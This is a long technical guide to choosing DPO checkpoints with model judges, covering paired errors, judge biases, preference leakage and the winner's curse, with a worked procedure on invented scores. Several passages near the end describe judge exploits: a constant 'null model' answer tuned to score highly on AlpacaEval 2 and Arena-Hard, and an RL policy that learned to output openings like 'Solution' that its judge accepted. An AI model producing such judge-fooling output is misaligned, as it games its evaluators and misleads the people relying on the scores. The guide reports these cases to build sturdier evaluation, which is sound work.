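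Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a mistake unless the deployed model will use that temperature. It changes the behaviour being tested, and Miller shows that it can increase the error. A model that answers yes to a question 60% of the time at a normal temperature answers yes every time at zero, so its score on that question becomes all or nothing.

### Comparing two candidates on the same prompts

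The choice between two candidates depends on the difference between their win rates. Suppose candidates A and B each face the same opponent on the same 500 prompts. Some prompts are easy for both candidates and some are hard for both, and this shared variation cancels out when one win rate is subtracted from the other.

| | B wins | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | 220 | 50 | 270 |
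| **A loses** | 30 | 200 | 230 |
| **Total** | 250 | 250 | 500 |

A's win rate is 54% and B's is 50%. Treating these as separate measurements gives the 4-point difference a standard error of 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +10. But the candidates had different results on only 80 prompts. If $a$ is the number that only A won and $b$ the number that only B won, the paired standard error is

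$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{a+b}{n}-\left(\frac{a-b}{n}\right)^2\right]},$$

which is 1.8 points here. The interval then runs from 0.5 to 7.5, which excludes zero. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) accordingly recommends reporting an interval for the paired difference instead of separate error bars for each system.

Pairing reduces the error less when the candidates' results differ more often. If A alone had won 110 prompts and B alone 90, their win rates would be the same as before, but the paired error would be 2.8 points, only slightly smaller than the error from treating them separately.

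*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and gives the rule of thumb that the standard error of the paired difference between two models is about equal to the standard error of one model's score. For 500 prompts and win rates near 50%, both are 2.2 points, which implies that the two models get different results on about a quarter of the prompts. Wang tested the rule only on tasks with right and wrong answers, so someone using a judge should calculate the error from their own results.

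Wang also found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the paired error than the choice of questions did. In one example, he compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on 500 coding tasks. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, but 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging over checkpoints could also help to compare two betas in DPO. It is less suitable for finding the best step within a run, because averaging checkpoints from both sides of a peak would flatten the peak.

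A smooth win-rate curve can also be misleading. Every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so the jitter between checkpoints reflects randomness in the answers but not in the choice of prompts.

For two close candidates, the judge can also compare their answers directly. This is impractical for a whole sweep, since comparing every pair of 20 candidates takes 190 sets of comparisons, while comparing each candidate with a fixed opponent takes only 20.

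### Agreement with people

In an early test of model judges, GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons between chat answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites this result to support using judges to screen candidates, but not as evidence that they are reliable in every domain.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested several newer judges on MT-Bench. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash with one of the study's bias-reduction strategies, agreed with people 71.0% of the time. Its kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.549. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 36%, close to the 33% expected if three verdicts (A, B or tie) were equally likely. If the 80% figure excludes ties, it isn't directly comparable with the 71.0%, and the lower figure doesn't show that judges have got worse.

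Random disagreement makes good and bad candidates look more alike. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the candidate, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%. The order of candidates stays the same on average, but detecting the smaller difference takes almost three times as many prompts.

A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still be biased. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges have quite different preferences. Three of its models favoured longer responses, while a fourth, Skywork, did not. Human labels also contain biases, which is why *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats agreement with them as a noisy target.

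### Biases that can change the ranking

A judge bias that helps every candidate equally raises all their win rates without changing their ranking. The ranking can be wrong if the judge gives higher scores for a trait that varies with beta or training length.

DPO tends to lengthen answers as training continues, so a judge that favours long answers could keep scoring a run higher after its content has stopped improving. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the typical size of this bias at 10–20%, compared with 5–15% for answer order and 10–25% for a judge's preference for its own model family. These are rough figures compiled from other work, but they are larger than most differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

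People also prefer longer answers when the extra text is useful, so a judge that often picks them is not necessarily biased. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures bias by subtracting the rate at which people choose the longer answer from the judge's rate on the same comparisons. If people choose the longer answer 55% of the time and the judge chooses it 68% of the time, the bias is 13 percentage points.

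*Judging the Judges* made a similar comparison for formatting. Two people and five model judges compared 30 pairs, each with one version in markdown (headings, bold text and bullet points) and one in plain prose. The people chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, while GPT-4o chose it about as often as the people did. With only 30 pairs, the 17-point gap could be partly chance, but the 40-point gap is too large for that. DPO can learn formatting quickly, so headings and bullet points are worth counting at each checkpoint. Judges also tend to reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

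A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure because those answers may really be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. To account for this, *PRIMEAPE* calculates how much more the judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. The difference was positive for most of the pairs it tested.

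*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with older models. Each row of the table shows one judge's length-controlled win rates for four models against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
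| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it. But it also scored the other three models an average of 6.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only about 6 points look like self-preference. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but these models were far apart in quality, and two checkpoints from one DPO run might differ by less than 6 points.

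### Length-controlled win rate

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a candidate would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{log-odds of a win} = \theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x.$$

Here $\theta$ is the general difference in quality between the candidate and the opponent. $\Delta L$ is the candidate's answer length minus the opponent's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less as the gap in length grows. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each prompt, $\gamma_x$, and how much that difficulty affects this candidate, $\psi$.

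After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the candidate's predicted probability of winning across prompts. Suppose $\theta$ is −0.2, $\phi$ is 0.6, and the prompt term is zero. When the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46. The log-odds are then 0.26, which gives a 56% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2, which gives a 45% chance. According to the regression, the judge prefers the candidate's answer because it is longer.

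To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to write concisely or in detail and compared the results with its own standard answers. The ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and the length-controlled one from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the p-value of 0.07 means the improvement could be due to chance. It also lowered the win rate of one DPO-trained Mistral model, whose answers were 28% longer than the opponent's, from 34.9% to 30.0%, and the model fell eight places in the win-rate ranking.

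Dubois and colleagues estimated prompt difficulty from more than 120 models on a public leaderboard. Someone using private prompts can estimate it from all the candidates in their sweep, or leave out the difficulty term, which mainly reduces precision.

The correction has weaknesses that matter for damaged DPO models. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalising large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary figure. A candidate that often stops mid-sentence could have its win rate inflated in the same way. The regression also has little basis for separating length from quality when a candidate's answers are longer by a similar amount on every prompt.

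It is therefore best to report both win rates alongside the average response length. If the ordinary win rate rises between two checkpoints while the length-controlled one stays flat, the later model has probably gained mainly by writing more. That is an improvement only if users want longer answers. Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression can control for other features, such as the number of lists.

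### When the judge also labelled the training pairs

Many preference datasets use labels from a model instead of people. If the same model or a closely related one is also the judge, DPO may raise the win rate by fitting the candidate to that model's particular preferences. Training on UltraFeedback and evaluating with AlpacaEval 2 is a common example, because GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's answers and AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge.

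Li and colleagues call this problem preference leakage. For their DPO experiment, they first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written data. They then labelled the preference data twice, once with GPT-4o and once with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and trained a model on each set of labels. Both labellers then judged the two trained models against each other.

Their leakage score measures how far the related judge's win rate for a model exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates, as a percentage of that average. They calculate this for both models and take the mean. When win rates are near 50%, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates in percentage points. For example, a score of 5% means that the related judge gives a model about 52.5% and the other judge gives it about 47.5%.

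| How the models learned from the labeller | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers it wrote | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on pairs it labelled | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

Leakage was much smaller under DPO than under SFT, which makes sense because a label contains far less of a model's style than a whole answer. The evidence for DPO comes from a single pair of models. If the two judges disagreed on 35% of prompts, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.6 points on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 2.1 on AlpacaEval's 805, so only the Arena-Hard result would be clearly distinguishable from noise. Still, a 5-point advantage would be enough to change which checkpoint looks best.

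Leakage could be larger when a model related to the judge also wrote the preferred answers, as in datasets that pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's. DPO then trains the policy directly towards the related model's style. Li and colleagues did not test this case.

Leakage also depends on how closely the judge is related to the data's source. In the SFT experiments, the average leakage score was 23.6% when the judge and the source were the same model, 8.9% when they were different models in the same series, and 2.8% when they were more distant members of the same family. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on subjective tasks such as writing.

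Asking the judge to be fair is unlikely to remove its bias towards related models. The judges could not reliably recognise answers from models trained on their own data, although a small classifier identified the source 82.4% of the time. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. But in a separate test against human labels, neither paraphrasing nor a warning in the prompt reduced the bias. Calibrating the judge's scores on a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the bias measure from 17.8 to 7.3.

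A simpler precaution is to use a judge from a different family. Barla and colleagues, for example, trained on GPT-4's labels and judged with Llama 3. If only a related judge is affordable for the whole run, an unrelated second judge can check a few checkpoints from across it. If the two judges agree on where quality peaks, leakage is a less likely explanation. If the related judge's win rate keeps rising while the other's falls, the later checkpoints have probably learned the labeller's particular preferences, and the earlier one is the safer choice.

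### Other ways to measure quality

Model judges are cheap enough to use on a whole sweep. *Judging the Judges* reports that its best judge costs about $0.001 per evaluation, so judging 20 candidates on 500 prompts in both orders would cost about $20, although stronger judges and longer answers would cost more. If a person took three minutes per comparison at $30 an hour, judging the same answers once would cost $15,000.

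| Measure | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Low, but each comparison needs one or two calls | Confident errors, and padding or formatting that adds little |
| Reward model | Very low, with one score per answer | Faults unlike those in its training data |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Low once the tests exist | Tone, clarity and helpfulness in open-ended answers |
| Human raters | High and slow | Errors that take expertise or time to find |

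A reward model scores each answer separately, so it has no order bias and its scores can be reused in comparisons with any other answer. But it may share the errors of its training labels, particularly if it was trained on the same pairs as the DPO model. *Preference learning made easy* trained a reward model and a pairwise judge to predict a third model's verdicts. The reward model was right 82.8% of the time on OpenAssistant conversations and 81.4% on Anthropic's dialogues, compared with 80.5% and 85.2% for the judge. Neither was better on both datasets. Predicting another model's verdicts may also be easier than predicting people's.

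Padding and flattery cannot raise scores on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems and code with tests. These tasks are a good way to detect lost abilities, but they cannot replace a judge for a chat model, since the learning rate that scores best on them can differ from the one that scores best with a judge, as Mahadik and colleagues found.

Human raters are most useful for checking the judge. With 200 comparisons drawn from the candidates, an agreement rate of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points. The sample should include answers from both early and late checkpoints, because a judge that agrees with people on the early ones may stop doing so once DPO has changed how the answers look. The human labels also show how often people prefer the longer answer, and this baseline is needed to tell whether the judge overvalues length.

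## Choosing among many candidates without overfitting to the judge

A sweep over seven betas, with five checkpoints from each run, produces 35 candidates. The candidate with the highest win rate may have been lucky with the prompts, or it may have a trait that the judge scores too highly on every set of prompts. Adding prompts reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't reduce the judge's stable biases and can make a biased choice more certain.

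### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose all 35 candidates have a true win rate of 50%, and a judge scores them on 256 prompts. Each measured win rate then has a standard error of 3.1 points. The highest of 35 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring candidate will have a measured win rate of about 56.6%. On new prompts, it would win 50% on average. This overestimate is known as the winner's curse.

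One of two identical models can score higher by chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) submitted two copies of the same model to Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. A developer who published only the better score would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

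The figure of 6.6 points assumes independent errors, whereas candidates in a sweep answer the same prompts and so share part of their error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, account for this in a study of systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep versions that score better. For equally good candidates, their formula for the average overstatement reduces to

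$$\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the expected maximum of the independent normal draws (2.1 for 35 candidates), $d$ is the share of prompts on which two candidates get different results, and $n$ is the number of prompts.

| Prompts on which two candidates differ | Overstatement with 256 prompts | Overstatement with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent results) | 6.6 points | 3.3 points |
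| 25% | 4.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 16% | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |

Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons implies that the results differ on about a quarter of prompts, which gives 4.7 points. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run may differ less often, so they give fewer chances for a lucky score than the same number of unrelated models.

Related image classifiers can be very similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Given their accuracies, the expected figure would be 62% if their mistakes were independent. Similarity was also high among models from a large hyperparameter search on a smaller dataset.

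Real differences in quality reduce the overstatement further, because more of the winner's lead is then real. Suppose the candidates' true win rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and two candidates differ on 25% of 256 prompts. Under Hu and Tang's model, the sweep picks a candidate only about 1 point worse than the true best, but that candidate's score overstates its true win rate by about 2.3 points.

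Hu and Tang checked the model by choosing the best rewritten instruction on some items and rescoring it on others. Across nine settings, the model predicted the share of the winner's advantage that survived rescoring to within about 6 percentage points on average. With only 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage survived.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much picking the best model inflates its score on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the best model on one half and scored it on the other. On average across benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.4 points, and their correction reduced this error to 0.7. On the full benchmarks, the estimated inflation was 0.5 points for AlpacaEval 2, with 805 prompts and 208 models, but 3.9 points for an instruction-following test with 50 tasks and 81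 models.

A practitioner can apply their correction to a sweep without collecting new answers. With 1,000 prompts, the practitioner draws 501 at random with replacement, finds the candidate that scores best on that sample, and records how far that score exceeds the same candidate's score on all 1,000. After several thousand repetitions, the practitioner averages the excess and multiplies it by the square root of 501/1,000, or 0.71, to adjust for the smaller sample. The result estimates how much to subtract from the winner's score. Each resample has to keep all the candidates' results for a prompt together to preserve the variation they share.

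This correction covers only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Xu and colleagues point out that generating new answers or rerunning the judge would add variation that the correction does not measure.

Selection can also distort published comparisons. Barla and colleagues reported each method at its best epoch on the same prompts, which slightly favours methods with noisier curves. *Don't stop me now* has a similar problem because it measured the shortfalls against the best test score in each run, which is partly due to luck.

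### Why fresh prompts leave judge bias in place

Suppose people prefer candidate A to the opponent 58% of the time and candidate B 55% of the time. The judge overrates A by 1 percentage point and B, which writes longer answers, by 5. With unlimited prompts, it would give A a win rate of 59% and B 60%. The table shows how often B would score higher if the standard error of the difference between the two win rates is about the same as that of one win rate.

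| Prompts | Chance that the judge ranks B first |
|---|---|
| 256 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The larger sample measures the judge's preference more accurately, but that preference is wrong, so testing on 10,000 fresh prompts would almost certainly lead to the same mistake.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gave the same answer to every prompt. The answer was irrelevant to all the prompts but designed to confuse the judge. It reached a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Its ordinary win rate was 76.9%, and length control raised it because the answer was short. Zheng and colleagues had tuned the answer on UltraFeedback prompts rather than the benchmarks' own, so the attack also worked on prompts it hadn't been tuned on.

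A DPO sweep is unlikely to produce such an answer by accident. Answers written only to persuade the judge won less than 1% of comparisons, and the successful one came from a deliberate search for an answer that would fool it. But the result shows that neither hidden prompts nor a length correction protects against a judge's faults.

Training against a judge can expose the judge's faults without anyone looking for them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, checked answers against a reference solution. The trained model collapsed into writing short openings such as "Solution", which the judge marked as correct. Answer length fell below 30 tokens and KL divergence rose sharply.

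Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with answers containing only punctuation or an opening phrase. On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" as correct 73% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, and Claude 4 0.5%. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and majority voting did not reliably help. These judges checked single answers for correctness, so the rates do not apply to pairwise comparisons, where a near-empty answer competes with a real one. The results still show that several judges can share a fault, and that adding votes from similar judges won't remove it.

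It is harder to tell whether fitting a benchmark's style of prompt counts as overfitting to the judge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that adding Chatbot Arena data while keeping the training budget fixed raised the score on ArenaHard, a judge-scored benchmark, by a relative 112%, with limited gains on other tasks. The model may have become better at that kind of request, learned what the judge likes, or both. Testing it on new prompts of the same kind with the same judge would not separate these explanations. Doing so requires human evaluators, tasks with checkable answers or a judge with different biases.

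### How much a sweep can learn from the judge

Choosing one of 35 candidates conveys at most $\log_2 35 \approx 5.1$ bits of information about the prompts and the judge's verdicts. Labelling 60,000 preference pairs with the same judge could convey up to 60,000 bits, one per label. A single selection therefore leaves far less room for fitting the judge than training on its labels does.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) turn this into a guarantee in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If an analyst has learned $k$ bits from a dataset, the chance of a misleading result in their next analysis of it is at most $2^k$ times what it would be with fresh data. For example, a fixed candidate with a true win rate of 50% has about a 0.08% chance of scoring at least 5 points too high on 1,000 prompts. For a candidate chosen from 35 using those same prompts, the chance is at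 most 35 times as high, or 2.7%.

The limit applies only to random error. If the judge overvalues length, a single bit is enough to choose a long-winded candidate over a better, concise one. Selection still cannot produce a model worse than the worst checkpoint in the sweep.

Repeated rounds of selection weaken the guarantee. Two successive choices from 35 candidates can carry 10.3 bits of information, and ten can carry 51. Someone who studies all the scores before designing the next sweep could learn much more. Without ties, a win rate on 256 prompts can take 257 values, or about 8 bits, so 35 win rates could carry up to 280 bits. At 280 bits, the guarantee is too weak to be useful, although actual overfitting may still be mild.

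An experiment by Dwork and colleagues shows that using the same held-out set for many small choices can make its accuracy estimates misleading. They generated random data with 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. The held-out set could not reveal the error because they had used it to choose the attributes.

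Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst sees. If a classifier's training and held-out scores are close, the analyst receives only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst receives the held-out score with random noise added. In the same experiment, this prevented the analyst from overfitting the held-out set.

A DPO team can use a simpler version by keeping a confirmation set that nobody uses to choose candidates. A script compares the chosen model's win rates on the selection and confirmation sets and reports only whether they agree within a tolerance fixed in advance. Each pass or fail reveals one bit, so three results multiply the failure probability by at most eight. The team can run a few such checks, but should not use the confirmation set to rank candidates.

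How fast the error grows with the number of candidates depends on whether earlier results guide the choice of later ones. Mania and colleagues say the error is usually roughly $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ models fixed in advance, but can be as high as roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ when models are chosen adaptively. Going from 35 to 350 candidates raises the error by about 28% in the fixed case and by a factor of 3.2 in the adaptive worst case. This favours fixing the whole grid before judging any candidate.

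#### What happens in repeated searches

Hu and Tang measured how much reusing a selection set inflates scores in loops that tried four new instructions per round on tasks with right and wrong answers. The final score on the selection set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The validation scores of two existing prompt optimisers also overstated their gains, by 26 and 7 points with 16 items.

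Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Even a few fresh prompts remove the selection bias, but a precise estimate requires many.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes that competitions with repeated submissions publish a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score, so entrants can't learn from tiny fluctuations. A DPO team can likewise replace its current model only when a new candidate leads by about two paired standard errors. The team should rescore the current model on the same new prompts as the candidate, because the current model's old score may have been lucky.

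Hu and Tang tested stricter acceptance rules, including one that chose on half the items and confirmed on the other half. Over whole runs, none of them beat simply accepting the highest scorer. A confirmation step makes the reported gain more accurate, but it does not by itself produce a better model.

### A selection procedure

The scores in the following example are invented. The judge compares each candidate's answers with the reference model's and sees each pair in both orders. The procedure needs 2,256 held-out prompts, divided before the sweep into sets of 256, 1,000 and 1,000. BramVanroy avoided running benchmarks on every model for fear of tuning on a test set. Separate sets prevent this because the prompts used to choose a model are never used to report its quality.

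#### Step 1: a coarse sweep

All 35 candidates answer the first 256 prompts. Before the judge scores any answers, a script should flag candidates that write empty answers, repeat the same answer across prompts or often reach the length limit. This check takes almost no compute and would have caught the null model immediately.

The checkpoints in the table are at 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the summed learning rate.

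| Beta | 6% | 12% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 54% | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 56% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 55% | 60% | 62% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 57% | 61% | 65% | 62% |
| 0.02 | 55% | 56% | 62% | 64% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 58% | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| 0.005 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 61% | 49% |

The highest score is 66%, at a beta of 0.01 and the checkpoint where half of the total learning rate had been applied. Several other candidates score within 3 points of it, about one standard error, so it is too early to choose that one. But the sweep has already ruled out the final checkpoints at the lowest betas and most of the very early checkpoints.

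#### Step 2: a shortlist on new prompts

The eight candidates at 62% or above go on to the next 1,000 prompts. A shortlist of eight is safer than one of three because a candidate just below the cut may be as good as one just above it. Assuming a paired standard error of 3.1 points, a candidate truly 6 points better than the last one on the list would miss the cut only about 3% of the time.

Using two stages saves money. Judging all 35 candidates on 1,000 prompts would take 35,000 comparisons, while the two stages take 16,960.

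| Beta | Checkpoint | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate, first 256 prompts | Win rate, next 1,000 prompts | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25% | 5 | 62% | 59.0% | 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 25% | 5 | 63% | 59.4% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 8 | 62% | 61.3% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 12 | 65% | 62.9% | – |
| 0.1 | 100% | 13 | 63% | 62.4% | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 15 | 64% | 62.1% | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 17 | 66% | 62.6% | 0.3 |
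| 0.05 | 100% | 23 | 62% | 61.4% | 1.5 |

The eight win rates fell by an average of 2 points, and the earlier leader's fell by 3.4. The winner's curse predicts such a drop, so it is not evidence that the new prompts are harder. Later comparisons should use only the results from the 1,000 new prompts, because the scores on the first 256 were used in choosing the shortlist and are therefore inflated.

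#### Step 3: the tie rule

Under the tie rule, a candidate counts as tied with the leader if it is less than two paired standard errors behind and no more than 2 points behind. The rule selects the tied candidate with the lowest KL divergence. Here the paired standard error is about 1.5 points. The two candidates at 5 nats are more than 3 points behind, so they are excluded. The other six count as tied, and the model with a beta of 0.1 at the 50% checkpoint has the lowest KL divergence among them.

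Choosing this candidate lowers the measured win rate by 1.6 points. The true loss is probably smaller, because selection inflates the leader's score. The candidate's KL divergence is two thirds of the leader's, and the curves from the 2024 sweep suggest that quality falls slowly as KL drops below its value at the peak. A model that has moved less from the reference model has also had less opportunity to pick up length, formatting and other traits that a judge may overvalue. The rule is based on this reasoning rather than on a direct test in DPO sweeps.

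The 2-point limit is necessary because two models can differ even when the comparison detects no difference. With few enough prompts, every candidate would count as tied with the leader, and the rule would choose a model that had barely trained. On the first 256 prompts, two paired standard errors are about 6 points, so without the limit the rule would have accepted candidates scoring 60%, up to 6 points behind the leader.

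The team should fix both thresholds before seeing the scores, because the confidence level can greatly change how many models count as tied. When Xu and colleagues grouped statistically tied models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the leading group had 13 models at their default 80% confidence level and 24 at 95%.

#### Step 4: one confirmation

The chosen model is then tested with checks that were not used in selecting it. The scores and pass marks are examples, and a team would adapt the pass marks and set them in advance.

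| Check | Result | 95% interval | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, 1,000 fresh prompts | 60.4% | 57.4% to 63.4% | Interval above 50% |
| Second judge, same answers | 57.8% | 54.7% to 60.9% | Interval above 50% |
| 2,000 mathematics and coding tasks | 0.4 points below reference | 1.8 below to 1.0 above | Interval above −2 points |
| 500 harmful requests | 12 unsafe answers, reference 10 | – | At most 5 more than reference, and no new kind of failure |
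| 200 human comparisons | 57.5% | 50.6% to 64.4% | Estimate above 50% |

- **Fresh prompts** remove the remaining selection bias. If the eight shortlisted models were equally good, the best score on 1,000 prompts would still be about 1.5 points too high. The tie rule usually picks a model below the top, so its bias should be smaller. The win rate to report is 60.4%, not the earlier 61.3%.
- **The second judge**, unrelated to the first or to the model that labelled the training pairs, tests whether the gain depends on the original judge's tastes.
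- **Capability tests** look for lost skills that a chat judge may miss. The interval assumes that the two models get different results on 10% of the tasks.
- **Safety tests** are separate because a more compliant model may win more ordinary comparisons. People should read every unsafe answer, since a difference of 2 in 500 could be chance. It is also worth counting refusals of harmless requests.
- **The human sample** guards against faults that both judges share. People should see the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. The 200 comparisons should be a random sample from the confirmation set so that their verdicts can also show how often each judge agrees with people.

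The team can name one fallback in advance, such as the next candidate by KL divergence, and test it once if the chosen model fails confirmation. If the fallback fails too, the team should not keep working down the shortlist on the same confirmation set until something passes, because that would turn confirmation into another round of selection. The next attempt needs new prompts and probably a change to the training.

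#### What the procedure costs

These estimates use the earlier prices of $0.001 per call for the first judge and $1.50 per human comparison, plus $0.01 per call for the second judge.

| Step | Comparisons | Judge calls | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 8,960 | 17,920 | 18 |
| Shortlist | 8,000 | 16,000 | 16 |
| Confirmation, original judge | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Confirmation, second judge | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
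| Human sample | 200 | – | 300 |

Human labour makes up most of the $356 total. Generating the candidates' answers for the judges would take additional computing time, at most about 11 hours at the speed Barla and colleagues report for an 8B model on one GH200. The capability and safety tests need another 2,500 answers from each of the two models.

A team on a small budget should reduce the number of candidates in the sweep before it cuts back on confirmation. Judging only three checkpoints per run in the first step reduces the work in that step by 40%.

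#### When prompts are scarce

With only 800 suitable prompts, a team could use 500 for both the sweep and the shortlist and keep 300 for confirmation. The confirmation estimate would then have a standard error of about 2.9 points. Reusing the 500 prompts inflates the selection scores a little more but doesn't bias the confirmation estimate.

Repeated splitting is another way to use a small set. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze the shortlist after tuning, then divide a separate pool of items many times. In each split, they use one part to set the weight on each candidate and the other to measure the result. Averaging over the splits lets every item serve both purposes, but never in the same split. In their experiments, the winner's own score could be optimistic enough to change whether tuning appeared to help.

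The estimate measures how well the selection rule performs on average, not the quality of the final model. Different splits may favour different candidates. Zhang and colleagues give some weight to every candidate instead of always taking the top one. A team that wants to measure the quality of the model it will release still needs prompts it has not already used.

### When the judges disagree

In the example, the original judge's win rate is 2.6 points higher than the second judge's. Suppose the two judges disagree on 240 of the 1,000 prompts, with only the original judge favouring the chosen model on 133 and only the second judge favouring it on 107. The paired standard error of the gap is then 1.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Both judges also prefer the chosen model to the reference, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

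It is more serious when the judges disagree about which model is better. If the original judge gives a win rate of 60% and the second gives 46%, the average of 53% hides the disagreement. The team should hold the release and compare the prompts on which the judges disagree, looking first at length, formatting, confident tone and refusals. If the original judge's extra wins come mostly from longer answers, a length-controlled win rate may explain the conflict. Another 100 human comparisons drawn from the disputed prompts will show which judge people agree with more often. These should not go into the overall human win rate, because the disputed prompts are not a random sample.

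The judges may also prefer different candidates. To find out, the second judge can score the whole shortlist on the selection prompts, which would cost about $160 at the assumed price. If both judges place the same candidates within the tie margin, the tie rule can be used to pick the one with the lowest KL divergence. If one judge clearly favours a late checkpoint and the other an early one, human raters should compare the two models' answers directly. With 200 comparisons, a preference has to reach about 57% to be distinguishable from chance. Below that, the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice.

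Once the second judge has helped choose the model, its judgments on the confirmation set are no longer an independent check on bias, even if the prompts are new. An independent check then requires a third judge or a larger human sample.

People can also disagree with both judges. For tone, clarity and usefulness, a clear human preference should decide, since the judges were meant to approximate it. For technical answers, raters may miss errors that tests or experts would catch, so the team should check correctness before treating the human verdict as final.
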